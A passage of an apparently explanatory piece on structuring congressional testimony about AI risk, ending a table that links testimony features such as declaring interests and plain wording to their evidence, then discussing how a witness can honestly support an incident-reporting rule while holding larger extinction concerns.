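| Explains why others disagree | An experiment in which giving both sides made scientists seem more expert |
| Describes an incident before giving the estimate | Practitioners' judgement |
| Replaces "p(doom)" and "misaligned" with plain words | Practitioners' judgement |
| Mentions extinction openly | Practitioners' judgement |
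| States what would change the witness's mind | The advice of the investigators of the 1976 swine flu programme |
| Declares interests | Ordinary honesty, and the need to judge a witness's motives |

None of the experiments tested a whole statement like this one. The order of the five parts is also a guess. Declaring interests first might build trust sooner, or it might lead the committee to focus on the witness's salary instead of the rest of the testimony.

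A senator may still ask why somebody who fears extinction wants only a reporting rule. A witness who has been open about the larger view can answer that reports would show how often companies lose control of their systems, which Congress needs to know before deciding on anything stricter, and that the treaty is a separate request. The senator can then support the reporting rule without agreeing to the treaty. A witness who had hidden the larger view would have to reveal it under questioning or mislead the committee.
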